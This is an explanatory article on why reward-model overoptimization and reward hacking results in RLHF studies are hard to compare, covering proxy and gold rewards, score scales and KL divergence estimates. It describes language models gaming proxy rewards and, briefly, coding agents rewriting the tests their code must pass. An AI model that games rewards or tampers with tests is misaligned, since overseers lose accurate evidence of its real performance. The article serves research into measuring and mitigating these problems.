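# Why reward hacking and overoptimization results are hard to compare across studies

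## How overoptimization is measured

Overoptimization occurs when developers train a language model, or select among its outputs, with a score that only approximates what they want, and the score keeps rising while the real quality of the outputs falls. Before that point, the score and the quality rise together. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

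Overoptimization resembles overfitting but is a different problem. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, measured by the same metric. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an overoptimized model really has improved on its training metric, but the metric itself is flawed. Detecting overoptimization therefore requires a second metric. The imperfect score used in training is called the proxy reward, and the score that a study treats as the truth is called the gold reward. Researchers call the model being optimized the policy, and the same model before optimization the reference policy.

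### Turning comparisons into a reward

The proxy reward usually comes from a reward model, which is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. It is trained on comparisons in which a labeller reads several responses to the same prompt and says which are better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

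To get from choices to numbers, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired contests. Each response *i* has a score $r_i$, and the probability that a labeller prefers response *i* to response *j* is

$$P(i \succ j)=\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad\text{with}\quad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of

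$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, this loss is 0.31. If it scores the rejected response 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. As Lambert points out, adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so the comparisons don't determine where zero should be. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that responses written by their labellers averaged 0.

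In the same project, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained this way predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data about 70% of the time. Some of the wrong predictions reflect disagreement between people, which no reward model could remove. The rest are model errors, and an optimizer that searches for high scores will tend to find outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly.

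### Two ways to optimize against it

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (most often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. This repeats over many batches of prompts. Most set-ups also charge the policy for moving away from where it started. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts with the reward

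$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *r* the proxy reward, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ the probability that the policy produces *y*. The coefficient λ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters more for overoptimization, because there is little evidence to support a reward model's scores on responses unlike its training data.

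Best-of-*n* draws *n* responses from the reference policy, without changing its weights, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With *n* = 1, this is the reference policy itself. Larger values of *n* select more strongly for proxy reward and require more computation per answer.

### KL divergence

A thousand training steps and a choice among a thousand responses have no common unit. To put them on one axis, researchers measure how far the distribution of responses has moved, with the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

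$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\parallel\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

To estimate the KL divergence, researchers draw many responses from the optimized policy. For each response, they divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy and take the logarithm, then average the results over all the responses. The divergence is in nats if the logarithm is natural, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical.

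Suppose a prompt allows just two responses, A and B. The reference policy produces each half the time, and the optimized policy produces A 90% of the time. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=0.9\,\log\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\,\log\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.529-0.161=0.368\text{ nats}.$$

Swapping the two policies gives 0.511 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, although many papers call it one. It also depends heavily on how rare a response was under the reference policy. A policy that always answers A has moved 0.69 nats if the reference policy gave A half the time, and 4.6 nats if it gave A once in a hundred tries. At 10 nats, a policy could always be giving an answer that the reference policy would give once in about 22,000 tries.

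A real model has far too many possible responses to sum over, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples for reinforcement learning. For best-of-*n*, they usually calculate it from *n* alone. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, the divergence was 1.2 nats for best-of-8 and 5.2 for best-of-512. A policy trained with reinforcement learning at λ = 0.10 reached 3.8 nats, and one at λ = 0.05 reached 19.

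### Why a reward model stands in for people

The obvious source of a gold reward is human judgment, which Stiennon and colleagues used. They trained a series of policies against one reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and under the heaviest optimization the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

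That curve has only a few points, and adding more would have taken a lot of human labelling. Estimating a preference rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 2,400 comparisons, so measuring twenty points for each of ten reward models would take 480,000. The dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released has fewer than 65,000 comparisons, and the training portion alone took thousands of hours of labellers' time.

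Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labelling by using a large reward model in place of the labellers. This model supplies the comparisons that train the proxy, and later scores the optimized policy. Each of these "gold" scores requires only one pass through a network, so the researchers could take as many measurements as they wanted and fit curves to them.

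The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. It doesn't measure any gap between the gold model and what people want, and Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their work. They also raised the possibility that reward models share errors with one another, in which case a proxy would agree with the gold model more than it would with a person.

### The 2022 experiment, step by step

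The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. In most runs, the policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that the researchers had first fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. The policy generated pairs of responses to many kinds of instructions, and the gold model scored both responses in each pair.

Gao and colleagues always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, however small the difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, a response that scores 0.1 higher should be preferred only 52% of the time. They had tried sampling labels with these probabilities but found the results noisier. Because the deterministic labels don't show how close the two scores were, the proxies were miscalibrated, and the researchers rescaled them afterwards.

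The researchers made 100,000 comparisons and held back a tenth for testing. They used the rest to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They also trained two smaller models, but left them out because they did barely better than chance.

Next came the optimization. The reinforcement learning runs used PPO with the KL penalty set to zero, except in one set of experiments on the penalty itself. The best-of-n runs went up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Nobody needs to draw a fresh set of responses for every value of *n* along the way, because one large pool per prompt will do. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), a recent study with the same basic design, writes out the arithmetic. Sort the *N* responses in the pool from lowest to highest proxy reward. If someone drew *n* of them at random and kept the best, the response at rank *i* would survive with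 probability

$$P_i=\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

In a pool of four with *n* = 2, the top response is selected half the time, the next a third of the time, the next a sixth of the time, and the worst never. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold reward for that *n*. When *n* equals the size of the pool, all the weight falls on a single response per prompt, so such a curve is noisiest at its right-hand end.

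Gao and colleagues give results for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters. At *n* = 10, the winning response was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At *n* = 100, the winner was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At *n* = 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. The proxy score rises with each new winner because the winner is the response with the highest proxy score, while the gold score fluctuates. The curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts. The example also shows a flaw in the gold model, which scores the pothole description higher than the correct answer.

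### Reading the plot

The main figure in Gao and colleagues' paper has one panel for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning. The horizontal axis shows KL divergence from the reference policy, and the vertical axis shows reward. Each proxy has a dashed line for its own score and a solid line for the gold score of the same responses. All the lines start at zero because Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference policy averages zero.

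From there, the dashed lines (proxy scores) keep rising. The solid lines (gold scores) rise more slowly, flatten, and in many cases turn down. The peak of a solid line is the highest gold score reached by optimizing against that proxy, and its horizontal position shows how far the policy had moved by then. Everything to the right of the peak is overoptimization. The vertical gap between the dashed and solid lines is the improvement measured by the proxy but not by the gold model. For larger proxies, the solid lines turn down later and more gently.

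The drawing's horizontal axis has a square-root scale, so the stretch from 1 to 4 nats is as wide as the stretch from 4 to 9. On a linear axis, the same curves would start more steeply and have a longer, flatter decline. The panels also have different ranges. In *Lecture 9* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert puts the KL divergence in the reinforcement learning panel at roughly ten times that of best-of-n. Gao and colleagues advised against using KL divergence to compare how much optimization the two methods had applied.

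### Choices behind the curve

A plot of this kind depends on four decisions that it doesn't show. The height of the gold line is in units of the gold model's scores, after any shifting and rescaling the researchers applied. The horizontal position of each point depends on how they computed KL divergence, such as with a formula in *n* or by estimating it from samples. Where they stopped optimizing determines whether the plot shows a fall, since the gold line only rises if the run ends before the peak. The peak is also specific to the chosen pair of proxy and gold models, so the same policies scored by another gold model could peak elsewhere or not at all.

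Later studies have used the same design with different settings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) took its gold scores from a reward model built on Mistral-7B and stopped at *n* = 405, or 5 nats. That is half the range of the 2022 best-of-n runs, so it would miss a decline that began at 7 nats. *APLOT* (2025) used a gold model with 27 billion parameters and averaged over 300 prompts. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) trained its own gold model, which matched human preferences on 75.2% of validation pairs, and converted the gold scores into win rates against responses from the dataset. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* drew 256 responses per prompt and ran reinforcement learning for 600 steps with a small KL penalty, whereas Gao and colleagues used none.

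Anthropic had used another variant, which Lambert also describes. Its researchers split their preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one and scored it with both. The second model serves as the gold model, but it is no larger than the proxy and no closer to human judgment. The experiment therefore detects only the part of the proxy's score that depends on which half of the data it was trained on. Errors common to both halves, such as labellers' preference for long answers, would raise both scores and look like real improvement.

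### Curves and counts

Much current work on reward hacking doesn't produce such a curve. It concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a code editor, and the reward often comes from a program that checks the result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacking by what the model exploits. This ranges from surface features that go with high scores, such as length or a deferential tone, to the environment itself, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests its code is supposed to pass. Overoptimization curves have mostly dealt with exploits of surface features, while studies of agents have mostly dealt with exploits of the environment.

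Researchers who study agents decide whether each attempt was a hack and report the share that were, called the exploit rate. Researchers who study overoptimization average scores across responses without classifying any response as a hack. The tornado answer affects their result only by adding −0.34 to an average. A gold curve can therefore fall because thousands of answers each became a little too long, even if a reviewer wouldn't call any of them a hack. An agent can also tamper with its tests in 2% of attempts while its average performance, by any honest measure, keeps improving.

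## Reward scales and the vertical axis

The vertical axis of an overoptimization curve shows the average score from a reward model, and these scores have no natural zero or unit. The zero and unit vary between reward models, and the zero can also differ between prompts within a single model. Two research groups that choose a different zero or unit for their plots will draw different curves from the same responses.

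### A separate zero for each prompt

Adding 5 to every score leaves a reward model's predictions as they were. The freedom goes further than that, because labellers normally compare only responses to the same prompt. Take a reward model *r* and add to its scores a number $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt *x* but not on the response. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ becomes

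$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)+C(x)-r(x,y_2)-C(x)\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change the Bradley–Terry likelihood. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition. A training set with 1,000 prompts therefore leaves 1,000 constants undetermined.

Suppose one reward model scores two answers to a chemistry question 1 and 2, and two poems written for another prompt 7 and 8. A second model scores the chemistry answers 10 and 11 and the poems 0 and 1. The scores within each pair differ by 1 in both models, so the models make the same predictions about every comparison in the usual datasets, which only compare responses to the same prompt. Yet the first model scores both poems above both chemistry answers, and the second scores them below. Labels that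 compared a poem with a chemistry answer would show which ordering is right, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyzes comparisons of that kind.

In a real network, one set of weights produces all the scores, so the constants depend on the initialization and on whatever features of the prompt the network responds to, rather than being random. The model card for NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward* warns that a higher score means a better response only when both responses answer the same prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) reports how much average scores differ between groups of prompts for seventeen released reward models. For the Nemotron model, they differed by 0.15 standard deviations between topics and, on single-turn prompts, by 0.32 between groups of different length. Some of that may be real, since the responses to one group of prompts could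 be worse, but it's impossible to tell from the scores alone.

These per-prompt constants do not affect which response best-of-*n* selects, because it compares only responses to the same prompt. They also cancel out of the gold gain (the mean gold reward of the optimized policy minus that of the reference policy) when both policies answer the same prompts.

When a method combines several reward models, adding a constant to one model's scores can change which response wins. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. One of their methods, worst-case optimization, gives each response the lowest of its five scores. To illustrate with two proxies, suppose proxy A scores two responses to the same prompt 1 and 3, and proxy B scores them 2 and 0. The lower scores are 1 and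 0, so the first response wins. Adding 10 to both of B's scores changes none of B's predictions, but the lower scores become 1 and 3, so the second response wins.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) raises this objection to taking a minimum or a median over reward models. To address it, the paper adds a small penalty during training on the square of $r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)$, the sum of the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The penalty pulls each pair's midpoint towards zero, so different models have roughly the same constant for a given prompt. Scores still aren't comparable between prompts, because zero corresponds to the typical training response to each prompt, however good or bad that response is.

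### A unit set by the labels

The Bradley–Terry formula also conceals a choice of unit. Let $q_i$ be the quality of response *i* on some fixed scale, and let *s* measure how erratically labellers judge it:

$$P(i\succ j)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{q_i-q_j}{s}\right).$$

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the usual formula is the special case in which the noise scale $s$ is 1. Comparisons determine only the ratio of quality $q$ to $s$, so a reward model trained on them learns $q/s$.

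If careful labellers prefer the better of two summaries 90% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices well scores the summaries 2.20 points apart, the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1. If hurried labellers prefer it 60% of the time, a model that fits their choices equally well scores the same summaries 0.41 points apart, about a fifth of the first model's gap.

Overoptimization experiments often use deterministic labels, which have no noise to set the unit of the proxy's scores. For a pair that the proxy orders correctly, the training loss is 0.31 at a score gap of 1, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4, so stretching the scores always lowers the loss on that pair. Pairs that the proxy orders incorrectly, weight decay and the end of training limit the stretching. The resulting unit therefore reflects the training recipe at least as much as the quality of the responses.

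Coste and colleagues also trained proxies on data in which they had mislabelled a quarter of the pairs. Because the error rate was the same whatever the gold gap, the best-fitting score difference for an easily ordered pair is log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. Their noisy proxies should therefore have more compressed scores than their noiseless ones, even on responses that both rank identically. Compression also affects their uncertainty-weighted optimization, which scores a response by the ensemble's mean minus a multiple of its variance. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a multiple of 0.5 is a heavier penalty, relative to the mean, when scores are on a larger scale.

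Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added noise differently, by sampling each label with its Bradley–Terry probability. This reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. That rate depends on the scale of the gold model's scores, so the same sampling rule would add a different amount of noise with a gold model on a different scale. If every pair had the same gap in gold score, a gap of 0.68 would produce the 33.6% rate, and doubling all the gold scores would cut it to about 20%.

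### Which mean and which standard deviation

To make scores comparable, researchers subtract a mean and often divide by a standard deviation, both computed over a set of responses. The set can cover one prompt or all of them, and the responses can come from the reference policy or from the policy at its current stage of optimization.

Gao and colleagues set each reward model's average score under the reference policy to zero. They also divided the gold scores by a standard deviation to give them a variance of 1, a step they later considered unnecessary but left in. In describing their method, they don't say which responses they used to calculate the variance.

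Gao and colleagues treated the proxies differently, choosing for each one a multiplier *c* that made its score differences predict the gold model's probabilities as well as possible. If the gold model gives one response a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 1, and the proxy scores the same pair 4 points apart, the best *c* for that pair is 0.25. They fitted *c* to a whole validation set of such pairs. It matters whether the gold scores are rescaled before or after this calibration. If the gold scores originally had a standard deviation of 2, and Gao and colleagues calibrated the proxies against them and then halved the gold scores, a flawless proxy would rise twice as high as the gold line.

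Gao and colleagues rescaled the rewards after the optimization runs, so the rescaling can't have changed the best-of-*n* selections. They thought it unlikely to have mattered for reinforcement learning either, because their training algorithm largely ignores the overall size of the loss. That argument holds only without a KL penalty, because when there is one, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient λ.

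Subtracting the reference policy's mean reward also hides differences between reference policies. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one gained less gold reward between its start and its peak, although it performed better overall. They plotted the reinforcement learning results both with the runs starting at different reward levels and with every run starting at zero. A reader who saw only the second plot could mistake the larger policy for the worse one.

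Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts, subtracted each prompt's mean, and divided all the gold gains by one fixed standard deviation. Dividing every curve by the same number can't move a peak or create a decline. They modelled the highest gold gain as $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$, where *M* is the number of training comparisons, and with their smallest proxy the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variance. The divisor doesn't affect how well the formula fits, but it does rescale *a* and *b*, so comparing them with coefficients from another study requires knowing the divisor.

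They don't say how they computed it, and there are two obvious candidates. One is the spread among responses to a single prompt. The other pools all the responses and so includes the differences between prompts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{pooled}}=\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\operatorname{Var}_x(\bar r_x),$$

where $\bar r_x$ is the mean score for prompt *x* and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance within prompts. The second term contains the arbitrary constants $C(x)$. If the standard deviation within prompts is 1 and the prompt means have a standard deviation of 2, the pooled figure is 2.24, and a gain of 1 becomes 0.45. The constants cancelled out of the gain and came back through the divisor.

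The theory in the same paper doesn't help here, because it draws the gold rewards for all responses from a single normal distribution and so has no differences between prompts, while the experiment does. The experiment's gold model comes from NVIDIA's Llama 3.3 family, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA trained its conventional Llama 3.3 reward models with a scaled Bradley–Terry loss, which still depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. For the proxies, Aouad and colleagues used each model's own standard deviation over the whole evaluation pool. If they computed that standard deviation before subtracting the prompt means, it includes the per-prompt constants too.

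Scaling gold scores by their spread within each prompt doesn't make prompts fully equivalent. Aouad and colleagues found that the scores for each of the four prompts they examined had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness from −0.75 to −0.22. When a prompt's scores are strongly skewed this way, its best responses tend to lie fewer standard deviations above the mean than a normal distribution would predict.

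The choice between the initial and the current policy can distort the results more. Optimization usually makes a policy's responses more alike, so their spread shrinks. In the following invented example of one policy at four checkpoints, the gold gain peaks at the third and then falls, while the spread within prompts shrinks from 1.0 to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3.

| Checkpoint | Gain ÷ initial spread within prompts | Gain ÷ initial pooled spread | Gain ÷ current spread within prompts | Current mean subtracted, then ÷ current spread |
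|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.54 | 4.00 | 0 |

The first two columns of gains have the same shape at different heights. The third column shows no overoptimization because the spread shrank faster than the gain. The last column is zero throughout because subtracting a policy's mean from itself always gives zero.

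This last procedure is a standard part of training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of responses to one prompt from the current policy, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *Restoring the Sweet Spot*). This works for training, where all that matters is which responses did better than the others. But the normalized rewards can't be used to track progress, because they average zero whether the policy solves 20% of problems or 80%.

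Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, may have run into the same problem. They repeatedly collected new comparisons, retrained the proxy and optimized the policy again. They compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. They first standardized the proxy and gold scores separately to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that two reward functions differing only in zero point and unit would count as the same.

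Wolf and colleagues obtained the scores by evaluating the policy on 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 training steps. They don't state in their appendix whether they recomputed the mean and variance at each evaluation. If they did, a fall in average gold reward can't affect the statistic, and the rise they found at high KL divergence shows only that the two distributions had come to differ in shape, for example in their tails. The statistic also doesn't depend on which gold and proxy scores belong to the same response. If three responses have gold scores of −1, 0 and 1 and proxy scores of 1, 0 and −1, the two sets of scores are identical even though the proxy ranks the responses in reverse order.

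Their plots of average scores can't have used scores centered at zero separately for each checkpoint, because the average gold score in the first iteration falls below zero beyond about 200 nats. Whether a negative score there means "worse than the reference policy" depends on whether the reference policy scores zero.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid these difficulties by taking the proxy's mean and standard deviation from the reference policy, which stays fixed during training. They train a policy to do well under the least favourable true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. They also show that the true reward's own mean and standard deviation do not affect which policy is best by this criterion, because changing them shifts and rescales every policy's score in the same way.

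### The gap between proxy and gold

The vertical distance between the proxy and gold lines is meaningless on raw scores, though many papers use it to measure how far the policy has exploited the proxy. Liu and colleagues define a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under the reference policy. Correlation doesn't limit the difference between the two averages, so the lines can start many points apart before any optimization. Coste and colleagues plot gold scores on the left-hand axis and proxy scores on the right-hand one, so how far apart the lines are and where they cross depend on the ranges chosen for the two axes.

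Shifting both lines to start at zero removes a constant offset between the two rewards but not a difference in units. For example, a proxy equal to twice the gold reward plus 3 ranks all responses perfectly, but when the gold reward rises by 1.5, the proxy rises by 3, and the plot shows a gap of 1.5 that looks like exploitation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler case, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant, and points out that best-of-*n* with such a proxy can't produce a systematic decline in the true reward, however many responses it draws. The same holds for any proxy that ranks responses in the same order as the true reward.

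Two common ways to put the proxy and gold lines in one unit give different gaps. Suppose that, under the reference policy, proxy and gold scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7, and that best-of-*n* raises the proxy by 3 standard deviations. The gold reward then rises without ever falling, by a total of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 standard deviations. If each line is in its own standard deviations, the gap is 0.9. If the proxy is instead calibrated so that a one-point lead predicts a one-point lead in gold reward, its gain is multiplied by 0.7 to give 2.1, and the gap is zero.

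Gao and colleagues' multiplier is a calibration of the second type, which complicates one of their interpretations. They suggest that the difference between the slope of the proxy line and the initial slope of the gold line shows how much optimization went into selecting for random noise in the proxy. But if the proxy were just gold reward plus noise, calibration would already have shrunk its scores to allow for most of that noise. Any remaining gap could come from mismatched units, or from errors that become more common as the policy moves away from the responses used for calibration.

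### Nonlinear transforms

Adding a constant to a gold reward curve, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change where it peaks. Nonlinear transforms of the scores can move or remove the peak, because each point on the curve is an average, and averaging transformed scores isn't the same as transforming their average.

Two such transforms are clipping, which replaces any score beyond a limit with the limit, and the log-sigmoid, $\log\sigma(r)$. The log-sigmoid is nearly flat for high scores and close to a straight line for very low ones, so an increase from 3 to 5 adds 0.04, while a decrease from −3 to −5 subtracts 1.96. In the next invented example, optimization improves most responses but worsens a growing minority. The last three columns show the change in the average since the start of optimization.

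| Gold scores of the responses | Raw | Clipped to between −2 and 2 | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| 80% at 3, 20% at −2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 70% at 5, 30% at −3 | 2.6 | 0.8 | −0.23 |

The raw average never falls. The clipped average peaks in the third row, and the log-sigmoid average peaks in the second and ends below its starting point. With the same responses and the same gold model, researchers would report no overoptimization, some overoptimization, or a policy that ended up worse than it began, depending on which average they used. The averages differ in how many excellent answers it takes to make up for a bad one. The comparisons used in training don't determine that number, so none of the three columns is the correct one.

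The effect of transforming the proxy depends on the optimizer. Best-of-*n* uses only the order of the proxy scores, so the log-sigmoid changes the plotted proxy curve but not the selected responses or the gold curve. Clipping creates ties, and the choice among tied responses is arbitrary. If the upper limit is at the proxy's 99th percentile, 500 draws include at least one response at the limit more than 99% of the time. Drawing more responses then no longer strengthens selection, so the gold curve is flat beyond that point. In reinforcement learning, both transforms change what the policy learns, because they shrink or remove the benefit of raising an already high score. The gold curve then describes a different policy, and a later peak may be a real improvement.

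### How one result can be both 75% and 58%

Percentages can mislead on a scale without a natural zero. Coste and colleagues report that, with 25% of the training labels wrong, their ensembles improved the final best-of-*n* gold score by up to about 75% over the average for single proxies. The figure in their abstract is up to 70%. These results used proxies with 44 million parameters and *n* = 12,500.

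An appendix to the same paper compares these policies prompt by prompt. The ensembles' responses had the higher gold score on 57.8% to 58.3% of prompts, depending on how the ensemble combined its members' scores, compared with the 50% expected if the method made no difference.

The percentage improvement depends on where the gold score's zero is, which Coste and colleagues don't report. If the single proxies ended at 0.4 and the ensemble at 0.7, the improvement would be 75%. Adding 1 to all the gold scores would make it 21%, and subtracting 0.3 instead would make it 300%. Subtracting 0.5 would put the single proxies at −0.1, so the formula would give −300% even though the ensemble scored higher. The difference of 0.3 and the win rate are the same in all four cases.

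Without label noise, the improvement was up to about 30%, so in percentage terms, ensembles helped more than twice as much when the labels were noisy. But the uncertainty-weighted ensemble's win rate was similar in both settings, at 57.2% without noise and 58.2% with it, each with a standard deviation of about one point across the five single proxies. One likely reason for the contrast is that the percentages are relative to the single proxies' final gold score. If noisy labels lower that score, the same absolute improvement is a larger percentage of it.

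A win rate doesn't measure the size of each win. Suppose an ensemble wins on 58% of prompts and loses on 42%. If every win and every loss is by 0.1 points, its average advantage is 0.016. If the wins are by 1 point and the losses by 0.1, the advantage is 0.54. Ensembles that mainly prevented a few disastrous answers could raise the average a lot and the win rate very little, so the 58% win rate doesn't prove that the benefit was small.

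The two measures can also disagree about where a method helps most. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies and the same label noise, the win rate was 72.3% for an ensemble that averaged its members' scores and 73.8% for the uncertainty-weighted one. By win rate, the ensembles did far better with these larger proxies than with the 44-million-parameter ones used for the 75% figure.

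## How KL divergence is computed

Studies calculate the KL divergence on the horizontal axis of an overoptimization plot with a formula for best-of-*n*, but estimate it for reinforcement learning. Under conditions described below, one estimator gives 16 nats and another gives 144 for the same policy. Reported values can therefore differ between studies because of the estimator, even though the axis has a true zero and a fixed unit, which make it look safer to compare than the vertical axis.

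### The best-of-*n* formula

Line up all the responses the reference policy could give to a prompt, from lowest to highest proxy reward, and give each a percentile *u* between 0 and 1. A single draw from the reference policy is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, so its density is 1. The best of *n* draws lands below *u* only if all *n* draws do. That has probability $u^n$, so the density of the best draw is $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two densities over best-of-*n* responses:

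$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step holds because the second integral equals −1/*n*. The formula gives 1.84 nats for *n* = 16, 5.91 for *n* = 1,000 and 10.0 for *n* = 60,000. Once *n* is large, doubling it adds about 0.69 nats, so reaching 16 nats would take about 24 million draws per prompt.

The best-of-*n* formula doesn't include the prompt, the language model or the reward model. Gao and colleagues and Coste and colleagues both used this formula, so *n* = 1,000 corresponds to 5.91 nats in both papers, no matter how differently their policies behaved.

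### When responses repeat

The derivation treats the percentile scale as continuous, so it assumes that no two draws are ever the same response. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that for a real language model the formula is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs. As *n* grows, best-of-*n* soon picks the better one almost every time, and the KL divergence levels off at log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps rising.

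If a model has ten equally likely responses, the KL divergence between best-of-*n* and the original model approaches log 10, or 2.30 nats, as *n* grows. The exact divergence for any *n* follows from the probability that best-of-*n* returns the response ranked *i* from the bottom, which is $(i/10)^n-((i-1)/10)^n$.

| *n* | Formula | True KL, ten equally likely responses | True KL, two equally likely responses |
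|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.73 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 2.30 | 0.69 |

In the ten-response case, the policy hardly changes after *n* = 100, so its gold reward hardly changes either. The formula still assigns these nearly identical policies KL values from 3.6 to 10 nats, and the flat line on the plot looks like resistance to overoptimization.

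Beirami and colleagues also showed that the formula's error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability that two draws from the reference policy are identical. At *n* = 1,000, this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 nats only if fewer than about one in 200 million pairs are identical. Short factual answers repeat too often to meet that condition, though long, open-ended ones easily can. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 9B, a Google model, "What is the capital of France?", the formula's result was already well above the true value at *n* ≈ 20. They picked their prompts by hand, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is.

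Coste and colleagues went up to *n* = 12,500, where the formula gives 8.4 nats. Their prompts came from AlpacaFarm, which includes questions like "What geometric shape has 5 sides and 5 angles?" A model answering that question 12,500 times will probably repeat itself a lot, so the true average KL divergence over their prompts is probably below 8.4 nats, though it's hard to guess by how much.

Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs one extra number, the reference policy's probability ε for the response that best-of-*n* selected. Write *F* for the value of the usual formula and *q* for $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, the chance that *n* draws all miss that response. The estimate is

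$$q\,\big[F+(n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)\big]+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{\varepsilon}.$$

When *n*ε is small, this estimate is close to the usual formula. When *n*ε is large, it levels off at log(1/ε). For ten equally likely responses and *n* = 10, it gives 1.38 nats, while the true value is 1.36 and the usual formula gives 1.40. The researchers conjecture that the estimate's average never falls below the true divergence. This held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests, but they haven't proved it.

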